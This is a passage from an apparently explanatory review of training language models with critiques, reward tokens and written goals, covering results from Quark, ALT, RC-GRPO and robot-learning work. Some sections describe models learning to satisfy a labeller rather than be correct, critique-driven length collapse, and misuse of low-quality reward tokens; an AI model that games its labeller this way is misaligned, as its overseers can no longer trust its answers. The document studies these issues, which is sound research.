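The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics, with a training set of 251,000 problems, and on general reasoning questions from several fields. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, was the critic. In the first stage the model wrote eight answers per problem. The researchers dropped every problem whose answers were all right or all wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer for each of the rest.

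They compared the method with two that use scores. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on the correct answers. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, used a score out of ten that GPT-5-nano gave in the same reply as its critique, so it learned from the same judge as the method being tested.

| Training | Average on five maths tests | Average on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
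| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Critiques, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The first stage alone did slightly worse than training on correct answers only, which Luo and colleagues attribute to noise in the unfiltered data. With the second stage, the method matched GRPO on average, but results varied by test. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard mathematics competition, GRPO scored 13.3% and the critique method 7.5%, but the critique method led on three of the other four tests. The result also depended on the training schedule. The maths average was 35.3% when each round used a quarter as many problems and was followed by one update instead of four.

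The researchers then tested the model on the same 500 maths problems with different critiques. It got 68.5% right under a fully favourable critique and 17.1% under a fully unfavourable one ("Incoherent and incomplete. Random and unfocused…"), compared with 63.8% for the untrained model. When the critique mentioned superfluous code, 74% of the answers contained code, compared with 23% under the favourable critique. So the model had learned to match its answers to the critique, and training on bad answers had not made its good answers worse.

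Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model already trained to follow instructions, hardly responded to the critiques. Its accuracy was still 77.4% when the prompt contained the fully unfavourable critique, and it wrote no code under any of the critiques. It could presumably interpret the word "incoherent", but a model also has to learn that a critique at the start of the input describes the answer it should write.

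"Without Scalar Rewards" describes the loss but not the whole procedure, because the researchers used GPT-5-nano's scores to choose the pool of favourable critiques from which they drew the wishes. The critic also had the correct final answer in its prompt, so it judged correctness more reliably than an ordinary user would. The researchers limited its critiques to adjectives and adverbs and forbade it to mention where a solution went wrong. A critique such as "Correct and clear; succinct and logically sound" gives more detail than a score, but it is closer to a handful of ratings than to a teacher's comments.

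The comparison also lacks a useful control, since Luo and colleagues did not run the same two stages with a plain "good" or "bad" token in place of the critique. Their results show that conditioning on critiques can match GRPO, but not how much the words contribute.

### Earlier experiments with words

Three older methods come closer to that control, because they put words where a reward token would otherwise go.

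*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) introduced a method, Chain of Hindsight, that shows the model a poor answer after the word "Bad", then a better one after "Good". The model learns to write the better answer with the worse one in its context. To stop it from copying the earlier answer, the researchers hid up to 5% of the preceding tokens at random. In a human evaluation of summaries with 75 raters, people preferred this method to RLHF in 45.3% of comparisons, preferred RLHF in 30.8%, and called the rest ties. Fuller wording added little. When raters compared a model trained with phrases such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary" against one trained with only the two-way labels, 74.3% of the comparisons were ties. The version with phrases won 15.1% and the other won 10.6%. (The paper's running text gives these figures as 14.1% and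 11.6%.) The researchers produced the phrases by filling in templates from the ratings, so the phrases contained hardly any extra information.

Hindsight instruction relabelling changes the instruction instead of adding a judgement. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the model tries to solve a problem under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If it fails, a program changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", which the model has followed. Schmidhuber's commands rest on the same idea, but here the command is in ordinary English. Across twelve reasoning tasks, FLAN-T5-large, a small model, averaged about 68% with relabelling, 56% when it trained only on its correct answers, and 35% with PPO. The method also used a loss that pushed the two instructions towards different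 outputs, so relabelling may not account for the whole difference.

The most direct comparison is with *Quark*. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) kept *Quark*'s recipe but replaced its five reward tokens with five phrases, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", and called the method ALT. The most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.148 for *Quark* and 0.082 for ALT.

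Part of that gap may come from the toxicity classifier, which Google updates over time. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored an existing *Quark* model with the late-2023 version, its score fell from 0.196 to 0.148. Their claim to have cut toxicity by 62% relative to PPO overstates the reduction because it compares a new score with an old one.

The experiment on summaries is a cleaner comparison, because the researchers trained both models themselves, with the same reward model and the same amount of data. One model used reward tokens and the other used words, from "Excellent" down to "Horrible". GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of a PPO model, and preferred the reward-token model's in 36% of cases and the word model's in 50%.

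In a third experiment, on dialogue, GPT-3.5 sorted responses into four categories. One model was trained with the categories written as phrases, such as "Harmless and very helpful", and another with the same categories written as numbers, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2", as in SteerLM. Using phrases raised the share of responses in the best category by 49% and halved the share of harmful ones. The model trained on numbers became less harmful partly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer.

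The phrases and the numbers contained the same information here, so the loss of information cannot explain the difference. The model had probably already learned a meaning for "very helpful". This supports the argument from familiar words, though the evidence comes from one model with 2.8 billion parameters and a single set of categories.

There was less support for the argument from information. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write free-form critiques of the summaries, the trained model was no better than the one they started from. GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary, and they suspect this was the cause. Luo's critiques may have worked where these failed because they came from GPT-5-nano, a newer model that also had the answer key.

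### Critiques too specific to wish for

More informative critiques tend to be less useful as goals. The adjectives in Luo's experiment applied to any problem, so the researchers could draw a favourable critique at random and put it in front of a new question. A critique such as "you divided by four in the third step instead of by two" contains much more information, but it fits only one answer to one problem, so it would not be a useful goal for a new question.

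*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a September 2026 survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, ranks training methods by how much of the verbal judgement they keep. ALT and the feedback-conditional policy keep the most, because the whole critique stays in the input. Methods that use the judgement only to decide which outputs to train on keep less, and those that reduce it to a score for each reasoning step keep less still. Methods that turn a comparison between two responses into a single number keep the least. Numbers lose the explanation, but Tayal and colleagues think the loss is increasingly justified because numbers are easy to produce in bulk.

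In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) use specific critiques differently. The model first uses a critique to revise its answer, then learns to give the revised answer without the critique. They note that people want a good answer at the first attempt and have no critique ready to supply. Reinforcement learning on whole conversations made the model better at revising after a critique but hardly improved its first answers.

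Their first method treats the revision as a demonstration. The model answers a prompt, gets a critique and revises. The training then makes the revised answer more probable as a response to the original prompt, with the first answer and the critique removed. The strength of the update is the revision's reward minus the average reward of the first answers:

$$A_i = R(x, y_i^{\text{revised}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_j^{\text{first}})$$

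Subtracting the average reward of the revisions themselves, as GRPO usually does, fails when critiques are good. If each of N revisions is right with probability p, there is a pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ chance that they all get the same reward, which makes the update zero. With eight revisions that are each right 95% of the time, this happens for about two-thirds of the prompts, so the model learns nothing from most of the critiques that worked.

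Their second method trains the model to predict the critique as an extra task. Both methods beat GRPO on puzzles, competition maths and creative writing. In Luo's experiments, the maths average of a model trained only to write critiques fell to 9.1%, so predicting critiques seems to help as a supplement but not as a replacement.

The general technique is self-distillation, which *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) describes as one model in two roles. The student receives only the question, the teacher receives the question and the feedback, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. The same procedure produces Nordby's metatoken, but here no token remains in the input after training. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the technique to feedback from the task's environment.

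Training towards a teacher doesn't always improve the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) identifies two ways existing versions of this method can fail. Moving towards a better teacher does not guarantee a higher reward at every step, and token-by-token corrections can miss an early decision that causes harm much later. The paper proposes a different objective that provably avoids the first problem and accounts for later consequences.

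Self-distillation keeps more of the critic's information, but users lose some control. Once the critiques are built into the model's default behaviour, a user can no longer get a different kind of answer by putting a different critique in the input.

### Choosing from what a system has already learned

The alignment researcher Seth Herd makes a version of the argument from familiar words that also covers agents other than language models. Most proposals for using reinforcement learning to align AI try to build a goal into the system by rewarding examples of it. Herd proposes letting the system learn about the world first, by whatever method works best, and then selecting its goal from the concepts it has learned. He calls this "goals selected from learned knowledge".

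He compares the problem to explaining kindness to an alien. Without a shared language, someone could show the alien many scenes of people helping each other, which is analogous to reward training. The alien might conclude that the scenes were about charity, or something else close to kindness but importantly different. With a shared language, the person could use the word "kindness" and add more words to narrow it down. If they could read the alien's mind, they could wait until it thought of kindness and signal "that".

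Herd sees this pattern in three existing proposals. In Steve Byrnes's plan for brain-like agents, developers strengthen the connections from the wanted concept to the part of the system that assigns value, while the agent is thinking of that concept. John Wentworth's plan is to find the process inside a trained network that searches for ways to reach a goal, and point it at a concept the network already has. The third proposal is to build an agent around a language model and give the agent its goal in plain language.

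Herd's main reason is that a system learns more from prediction than from reward. A text prediction can be checked against everything that came next, whereas a reward is one number for the whole attempt. He expects concepts learned from prediction to be richer and to carry over better to new situations. When a reader asked for evidence of this, he said he knew of no rigorous comparison and was relying on a common opinion among researchers.

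Another reader raised the more basic objection that reward training may also select goals from learned knowledge. According to one hypothesis, RLHF works by conditioning, which means that it brings out one of the many kinds of behaviour the model learned in pretraining. Herd agreed, and added that reward training probably selects goals from learned knowledge even if the hypothesis is false. But he said the goals it selects may be poorly specified and dangerous, such as doing whatever people liked in the situations that training covered. He suggested that "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name for his idea.

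Both approaches depend on the concepts the model already has, so the quality of those concepts doesn't favour words over rewards. Stating the goal in words still has the advantage that developers know which words they chose. If they reward examples or use a reward token instead, they have to work out afterwards which concept training reinforced.

A stated goal also has to motivate the system. One reader compared the system to a child who knows that hitting friends is bad because his mother said so, and who cares only because he is attached to her. Herd replied that parents can only suggest goals, while his approach would set them by changing the system's weights. That answer fits Byrnes's plan better than the plan for language model agents, where the goal is a sentence in the input and the model acts on it only if earlier training has taught it to. Without that training, a model can ignore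 the goal, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ignored the critiques in its prompt.

### Ambiguous words, wrong critiques and untested wishes

Words are ambiguous, and their meaning can shift as a system learns more or meets new situations. This is one reason Herd prefers a modest first goal, such as doing what the developers mean and checking with them, over something as open as human flourishing. Vagueness seems to do limited damage in everyday feedback. Luo and colleagues also trained a model on imitations of casual user comments, such as "I'm satisfied with the final result". Its maths average was 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for professional-style critiques under the same settings and 27.0% for the untrained model. The imitation users had the answer key in their prompt too, so real comments might help less.

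A harder problem is that a phrase also elicits whatever accompanied it in training. The critique that mentioned superfluous code began with "Correct and clear", yet accuracy under it was 53.9%, compared with 68.5% under the fully favourable critique. Perhaps the training answers with unnecessary code were more often wrong. Asking for brevity also caused trouble. When the wished-for critiques included "concise", the model wrote shorter answers, the critic praised them for being concise, and each round of training shortened them further until training became unstable. Luo and colleagues solved this by removing every wish about length. So a developer who states goals in words still has to find out which words are safe to use.

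Wrong critiques do the same harm as wrong scores. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the critic calls 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones "correct". A model asked for "correct" answers then gives right ones 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82% of the time, by the conditioning rule. Tayal and colleagues warn that models that learn from whole critiques may also learn to follow any critique, including a mistaken one. This matters most when a model revises its work in response to a user who is wrong. The survey recommends training separate models as critics, which tend to do better than a model that judges its own work.

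The critique a user specifies as the goal may also never have occurred in training. The loss is an average over critiques that the critic wrote, so it doesn't constrain how the model responds to any others. Luo and colleagues state formally that their guarantee covers only feedback that can arise from the starting model's own responses. On hard tasks, the unmixed praise that a user would ask for is rare or absent.

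They expect the model's knowledge of language to fill the gap, as it does in image generators. A generator trained on pictures of bananas on tables and men on surfboards can draw a banana riding a wave. Similarly, a model that has seen "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong" might work out what "correct and fast" means. Their experiments don't test this, because the critiques they used as wishes all came from the pool the model had trained on. Results from related work are mixed. Tayal and colleagues call new combinations of familiar requirements an open challenge for agents that follow instructions, and cite a test in which the best language models reached only about 75% coverage.

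The second stage can partly make up for this. If even one response in fifty earns the critique the user wished for, the critic will write it, and the next round of training will include a real example. But if no response earns it, the model gets no examples, however clearly the user worded the wish.

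## The case for reward tokens as an aid to reinforcement learning

Some researchers use reward tokens inside a loop of writing, scoring and training to get more responses that fulfil a wish. In their view, repeating the loop produces the improvement, and the tokens help the model find better responses or learn more from the ones it has.

### Sort, train, sample again

Lu and colleagues built *Quark* around such a loop in 2022. To make GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, less toxic, they had it continue 85,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text, and used the scores from Google's toxicity classifier to sort the continuations into *Quark*'s five groups. In each round, the model trained on all five groups equally, then wrote new samples with the top token. The training looks for weights θ that maximise

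$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) \;-\; \beta \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\big)\Big]$$

Here rₖ is the token for response y's group, and p₀ is the original GPT-2. The first term is ordinary next-token training. The second is a KL penalty applied at every token with weight β = 0.05. Raising β made the text more fluent and slightly more toxic.

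When each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, the most toxic one had an average toxicity score of 0.527 for GPT-2, 0.218 after PPO and 0.196 after *Quark*. *Quark*'s text was also somewhat more fluent than PPO's, as measured by a larger language model. But when human raters compared the two methods on these prompts, they judged *Quark*'s text less toxic in 12% of cases and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. On this evidence, *Quark* matched PPO without the second network that PPO needs.

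Unlikelihood training, a more direct method that lowers the probability of repeated words, reduced repetition in GPT-2 more than *Quark* did. Combining the two worked better than either alone.

### What a second round does

In the example with answers A, B and C, a second round of training on what the model wrote when asked for "good" amounts to squaring each answer's chance of a good rating. Each further round adds one to the exponent.

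| Rounds | A | B | C | Share rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 80% |

After n rounds, a perfect learner would follow

$$p_n(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{high} \mid x, y)^n$$

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to the same distribution as n rounds if the reward is log p(high | x, y) and the penalty has a weight of 1/n. Each extra round therefore has the same effect as lowering the penalty's weight. After ten rounds, the model is almost indistinguishable from a maximiser, and about 90% of its answers are rated good.

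*Quark* doesn't follow this formula exactly because it keeps its old samples. If the second round trained on equal numbers of answers from the base model and from the first round, asking for "good" would give a share of 67% instead of 73%. But answers need higher rewards to get *Quark*'s top token as the pool improves.

### When every attempt gets the same reward

Modern reinforcement learning for language models has a problem that reward tokens might help with. GRPO draws a group of attempts at the same task and gives attempt j the advantage

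$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where Rⱼ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. As with the revisions in Song and colleagues' work, identical rewards make every advantage zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) counts this among GRPO's notable limitations, since generating the group has already used computing power.

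Developers often fine-tune the model on perfect examples before reinforcement learning. This leads it to repeat nearly the same attempt every time, so the attempts in a group are more likely to all earn the same reward. If each of five attempts succeeds with probability 0.95, about 77% of groups contain no differences in reward.

Zhong and colleagues address this in *RC-GRPO* (February 2026) by training the model in two stages. In the first, the model trains on 1,440 records of tool use, half of them successes and half failures, each with a high-reward or low-reward token in the user's first message. In one failure, a file is copied when the user wanted it moved. In the second stage, the program picks one of the two tokens at random for each of the five attempts in a GRPO group. If the high-reward token leads to success 95% of the time and the low-reward token 5% of the time, all five attempts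 succeed or all five fail in only about 6% of groups. After training, the model always gets the high-reward token.

They tested this on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which an agent must use tools such as a file system or a ticketing service over several steps. An attempt succeeds only if the agent makes every required call and leaves the system in the right state.

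| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25% | 0.00% |
| Successes only | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Successes only | GRPO with varied tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Successes and failures, with tokens | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Successes and failures, with tokens | GRPO with varied tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Varying the reward tokens did not help models that had never been trained to use them. Most of the gain appeared with the first stage, even when ordinary GRPO followed it.

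The test has only 80 tasks, as the paper's appendix confirms, so each task is worth 1.25 points. Varied tokens raised the Llama model's score by two tasks, from 37 to 39, which could easily be chance. They raised Qwen's score by nine tasks, from 59 to 68. If the two scores are treated as independent, that gain is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference between the ordinary recipe, at 39 tasks, and the full method, at 68, is much too large to be chance.

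But these runs differed in more than the tokens. The first stage went through its 1,440 records five times, while ordinary fine-tuning went through 720 records twice, so the models with tokens had five times as much fine-tuning. The batch size in reinforcement learning was 256 for the full method and 64 for ordinary GRPO. The failed attempts all came from Qwen2.5-7B, so Llama was trained on another model's mistakes, which may be one reason the method helped it less.

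The full method also beat several closed models, the best of which was Claude Opus 4.5 at 61.25%. But the closed models had not been trained on this benchmark, and the trained models may have seen close relatives of some test questions during training. The benchmark has four versions of each question, and Zhong and colleagues write that they kept all versions of a question on the same side of the train-test split. The test should then contain 20 questions of each version, but the counts are 18, 17, 22 and 23.

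### Does more variety mean more learning?

Zhong and colleagues prove that the tokens keep some variety in each group. If the average rewards under the two tokens differ by at least ε, and a share p of attempts gets the high-reward token, then in a group of G attempts

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] \;\ge\; \frac{G-1}{G}\; p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2$$

With five attempts and equal shares, the bound is 0.2ε². This guarantees that the updates don't vanish, but it doesn't guarantee that they are useful. Suppose every attempt with the high-reward token succeeds and every attempt with the low-reward token fails. Within a group, all the successes get the same positive advantage, so training makes whichever successful attempts it happened to draw more probable. Over many draws these pushes cancel out, because for attempts τ that the model itself generates

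$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{high})}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau \mid \text{high})\big] = 0$$

To improve at the behaviour users will ask for, the model needs differences among attempts with the high-reward token, and ordinary GRPO can find those too. Attempts with the low-reward token could still help indirectly, because both tokens use the same network and learning to avoid a mistake under one may carry over to the other.

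The training logs don't settle this, but they make it unlikely that the tokens work simply by making the model more random. In the full method, the randomness of the model's choices fell by about half during training while its reward rose. Zhong and colleagues also report the gap between the highest and lowest advantage in a group, which averaged 3.58 late in training for the full method and 3.46 for ordinary GRPO after the same first stage. These figures can't describe single groups, because their formula never gives a gap above 2.5 with five attempts and pass-or-fail rewards. However, 3.58 is the largest gap possible across a whole batch if the software used the sample standard deviation, which differs slightly from the one in the formula. The measure therefore probably reflects the extremes of each batch, in which case it doesn't show how many groups had differences to learn from.

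Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, make better use of groups that already contain both successes and failures. When GRPO evaluates a correct answer, their method shows the model the wrong answers from the same group, and when it evaluates a wrong answer, the method shows the correct ones. The model sees this extra context only during training. Accuracy on maths tests rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points. The method can't help when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, because there are no opposite answers to show.

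### Varying the approach with written instructions

Instructions in words can also vary the attempts in a group, and the model needs no first stage of training to learn what they mean. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein published this approach in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (August 2026). They used five fixed instructions for mathematics, one of which is to look for a symmetry in the problem. Claude models proposed candidates, and the researchers kept those that together helped a small model, Qwen3-4B, solve the most training problems.

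In each group of eight attempts, five each get a different instruction and three get none. The instructions describe ways to approach a problem, so the model never has to fail on purpose. An instruction that doesn't suit a problem only wastes one attempt.

Users won't know which instruction suits their problem, so the researchers also trained the model to do without them. The full objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y, x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{+}(\cdot \mid x, I)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

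The first term is the usual reward, for attempts made under an instruction I. The second term moves the answers that the model gives without an instruction towards p⁺, the distribution of correct attempts under I. Song and colleagues used this kind of self-distillation with critiques, but here a general instruction replaces feedback on a particular answer.

Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on five maths tests was 24.4% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and 25.6% with the new method. This is a relative gain of 5.0%, averaged over five training runs, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.6 points for the difference. Without the second term, the gain was only 0.5 points and could be due to chance. The second term distils only correct attempts. In a single run that distilled wrong attempts as well, the model scored 12.9% below DAPO in relative terms.

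With a longer limit on its answers, the same model improved from 28.7% to 29.7%. But Qwen3-4B did no better with the method than without it (34.5% against 36.1%, with a lot of variation between runs). Dilkes and colleagues attribute this to the instructions' effect on the models before training. They gave each model 256 tries per problem and measured the share of problems it solved at least once. The instructions raised this share from 51.2% to 54.4% for the smaller model and lowered it from 63.3% to 55.8% for the larger one, so the larger model had no new solutions to learn from. They recommend this comparison as a check before training because it takes little compute, though so far the evidence for it comes from only two models.

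### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Reward tokens may be more useful for robots, because robots can't produce thousands of new attempts after every update. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model at the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The label in the model's input is ordinary text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

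A second network, the value function, estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. Each step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large penalty. The advantage of an action at time t is

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

where r is the reward at each step and V(o) is the estimated value of what the robot observes. Suppose the value function expects 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it expects only 900. The robot has used 50 steps and removed 100 from the estimate, so the advantage is 50. A dropped shirt would raise the estimate and make the advantage negative.

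The label is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold, which the researchers usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they set it so that only 10% did. Human corrections always counted as positive. The researchers left the label off 30% of the training examples so the model could also act without one.

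The researchers restarted each round of training from the pretrained model instead of continuing from the last round, which they found helped prevent drift. On espresso and varied laundry, the model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as it had before learning from its own attempts, and its failure rate fell by about half. Folding T-shirts and shorts became 50% faster over two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections. Box assembly got slower at first, then reached twice its original rate after the second round.

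Another experiment targeted a single mistake, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to the robot's own attempts alone, but its appendix lists 658 episodes with human corrections for the same experiment, so those corrections may have contributed to the improvement.

Amin and colleagues also trained on the same data with two methods that don't use a label. PPO performed much worse. Advantage-weighted regression, which gives weak actions less weight in training, succeeded fairly often but produced a slower robot. The comparison put PPO at a disadvantage because it works best with fresh attempts after every few updates. PPO also requires the probability of each action, which is difficult to compute because of how the model generates movements. These obstacles exist in robotics but not in language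 models.

The system still depends on people to judge success and reset the scene. It also explores very little, since new behaviour comes only from chance variation and human corrections.

### What the token adds when training can raise the score directly

Lu and colleagues came closest to testing this question for language models by removing parts of *Quark*. On their validation prompts, the most toxic of 25 continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.194 with the full method, and 0.286 when the model drew new samples with random reward tokens instead of the top one. Sampling with the top token therefore improved the search for less toxic text.

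The tokens' contribution to the training step is less clear. A version with no tokens, trained only on the top fifth of the pool, scored 0.263. Another version, trained on the same fifth but with the top token in every input, scored 0.115, although its text was much less varied and less fluent. A token that appears in every input gives the model no information, so something else must explain most of the difference between these two versions. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the value of labelling good and bad text.

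In *RC-GRPO*, reinforcement learning also weakens the tokens' effect. The reward doesn't depend on which token the model received, so an attempt that succeeds under the low-reward token gets a positive advantage. Training therefore pushes the model to succeed under both tokens, and ε, the difference that guarantees variety, shrinks. The KL penalty slows this by holding the model close to its behaviour after the first stage. Without the penalty, the two tokens could end up meaning the same thing after enough training.

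*Quark* avoids this because its lower tokens stay linked to worse text. Those tokens can be misused, like Dearnaley's crime tag, so Lu and colleagues suggest deleting their vectors before releasing a model. That would make such text harder to request but wouldn't remove what the model has learned.

Labels can also be useful after reinforcement learning has finished. Ai, Amin and colleagues (April 2026) used them in *$\pi_{0.7}$* to combine what several specialist robots had learned. Their training data included attempts from the reinforcement learning runs of $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, along with failures and clumsy human demonstrations. Labels in the input gave each episode's speed and its quality from 1 to 5, and another marked stretches where the robot made a mistake. To use the model, they set the labels to quality 5, no mistakes and a time faster than most in the data.

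The resulting model matched the specialists on their own tasks without further training, and was faster on varied laundry and boxes. To test the labels, the researchers trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the laundry data, with and without labels. Each addition of data improved the model trained with labels, even though the average quality fell, while adding the weaker data could make the model trained without labels worse.

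## What a score token comes to mean

A newly added token has no meaning to a language model at first, because the network stores it as a list of numbers that training has not yet shaped. Putting it in the input therefore does nothing useful. Zhong and colleagues' models, for example, gained nothing from varied reward tokens without the training stage that gave those tokens meaning.

The least invasive way to teach a model a new token is to train only the token's embedding and leave the rest of the network unchanged. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes this for adding new words to a model. The model's output doesn't change when the new word is absent, and the word can only bring out behaviour that the network could already produce. Conditional training adjusts the whole network, so the model can also learn new behaviour to go with the token. With either method,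 the token gets its meaning from the training examples, so a reward token comes to stand for whatever separates the texts that the labeller scored high from those it scored low.

### Goals that produce the same labels

Developers usually want the token to stand for something that goes beyond the labelled examples, such as being correct. Suppose they have a goal G in mind, and some other goal G′ would give every text in the training set the same label. For any weights θ, the training loss is then the same under both goals:

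$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, G(x_i, y_i)\big) \;=\; -\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, G'(x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Training therefore produces the same model whichever goal the developers had in mind. G and G′ may still differ on texts outside the training set, and the token's effect there depends on how the network happens to generalise.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) created this kind of ambiguity on purpose in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict a restaurant review's score from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambience had a 3 or a 4, and every other review had a 2 or less. "The customer was happy" and "the review mentions ambience" therefore predicted the scores about equally well. On test reviews with the pattern reversed, the model was less accurate than one trained on data without the pattern. These models predicted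 scores rather than generating text to match them, but a reward token trained on the same scores would have the same ambiguity.

The goals "good" and "looks good to the labeller" are especially hard to separate. Suppose a labeller judges 1,000 answers and mistakes 50 convincing but wrong ones for correct. The labels then fit "convinces the labeller" in all 1,000 cases and "correct" in only 950. The two goals predict different labels only in the 50 cases where the labeller is wrong, and there the label fits the wrong goal. A model might still treat 50 scattered mistakes as noise, but if the mistakes share a feature, such as a confident tone, it can learn that pattern too. As with Korbak and colleagues' toxicity classifier, more labels from the same labeller don't help.

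The argument also applies to a reward model trained on the same labels, so it isn't a reason to prefer reinforcement learning. It does mean that developers need another source of information about what they want, such as a better labeller, several scores instead of one, or words whose meanings the model has already learned.

### Selecting a meaning and composing one

Nordby claims that a single token can point to a very detailed meaning, while Luo and colleagues complain that a score contains only a few bits. Both are right, because the model's weights hold the detailed meaning and the token in the input only selects one of the meanings learned in training.

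Suppose a model accepts scores for five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, humour, length and politeness), with ten levels each. A user can choose among 10⁵, or 100,000, settings, which allows fine adjustments to those five attributes but gives no direct control over a sixth. The user can get a low reading level, for example, only by finding a setting that happens to produce one. A written request can combine familiar ideas in a way that nobody prepared for, so a user could ask for a correct answer that would reassure a worried ten-year-old without needing a token for ten-year-olds.

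In practice the contrast is less sharp, because a reward token usually shares the input with a prompt. When "good" precedes an unusual instruction, it means a good response to that instruction. The token adds a fixed standard of what counts as good to the new combination described in the prompt.

The 844 features that Castillo and colleagues used were meant to get around the limit of a short list, but the right combination for a request is hard to find. For each test concept, they calculated a suitable combination directly from example texts. They then tried to get the same result from a one-sentence description by picking the features whose English descriptions were most similar to it. The two combinations had a cosine similarity of only 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. A learned correction raised the similarity to 0.41 for concepts outside its training data. The English description of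 a feature is therefore a poor guide to what it does inside the model.

They also compared the two kinds of request by training two versions of Pythia on the same steered conversations. One version was given the wanted concept as an instruction in words, and the other was given a list of features and levels. By their count, the version with words expressed 47 of 50 test concepts and the version with the list expressed 33. They note that the comparison favours the version with words. The list also had to approximate each concept with features chosen in advance.

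### Niceness plus correctness

Nordby gives an example of how a single score can make a goal ambiguous. Suppose a labeller rates answers separately for niceness and correctness. Model A gets the sum of the two ratings in its input, and model B gets both ratings. A user can ask model B for an answer that is extremely nice and completely wrong, and to produce one, the model has to distinguish niceness from correctness. Model A never has to learn that distinction, and a request for a high total could produce a nice answer that is wrong, a rude answer that is right, or something in between.

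Suppose niceness and correctness ratings each run from 0 to 10 and all 121 combinations are equally common. Nine combinations add up to 12, with correctness anywhere from 2 to 10, so someone who asks for a total of 12 is as likely to get a correctness of 2 as a correctness of 10. A request for 20 is unambiguous because only one combination adds up to 20, but the model may have trained on very few answers that earned it. A single "good" token for every total of 15 or more would cover 21 combinations, including one with a correctness of only 5.

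Nordby suspects that this blurring is one reason why RLHF can damage a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Nobody scores calibration, so training can sacrifice it for something that counts towards the total. He proposes adding more scores. If an authoritative tone harms calibration, developers can give calibration its own score, and the model then has to learn how the two differ. He acknowledges that real human feedback isn't a plain sum, since people treat some qualities as requirements that nothing else can make up for.

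Separate scores only help if the training text contains answers on which they differ. If every nice answer in the data is also correct, and every rude one is wrong, the two ratings always rise and fall together. The model can then use either as a substitute for the other, so the separate scores are as ambiguous as a single one.

### Several scores in one input

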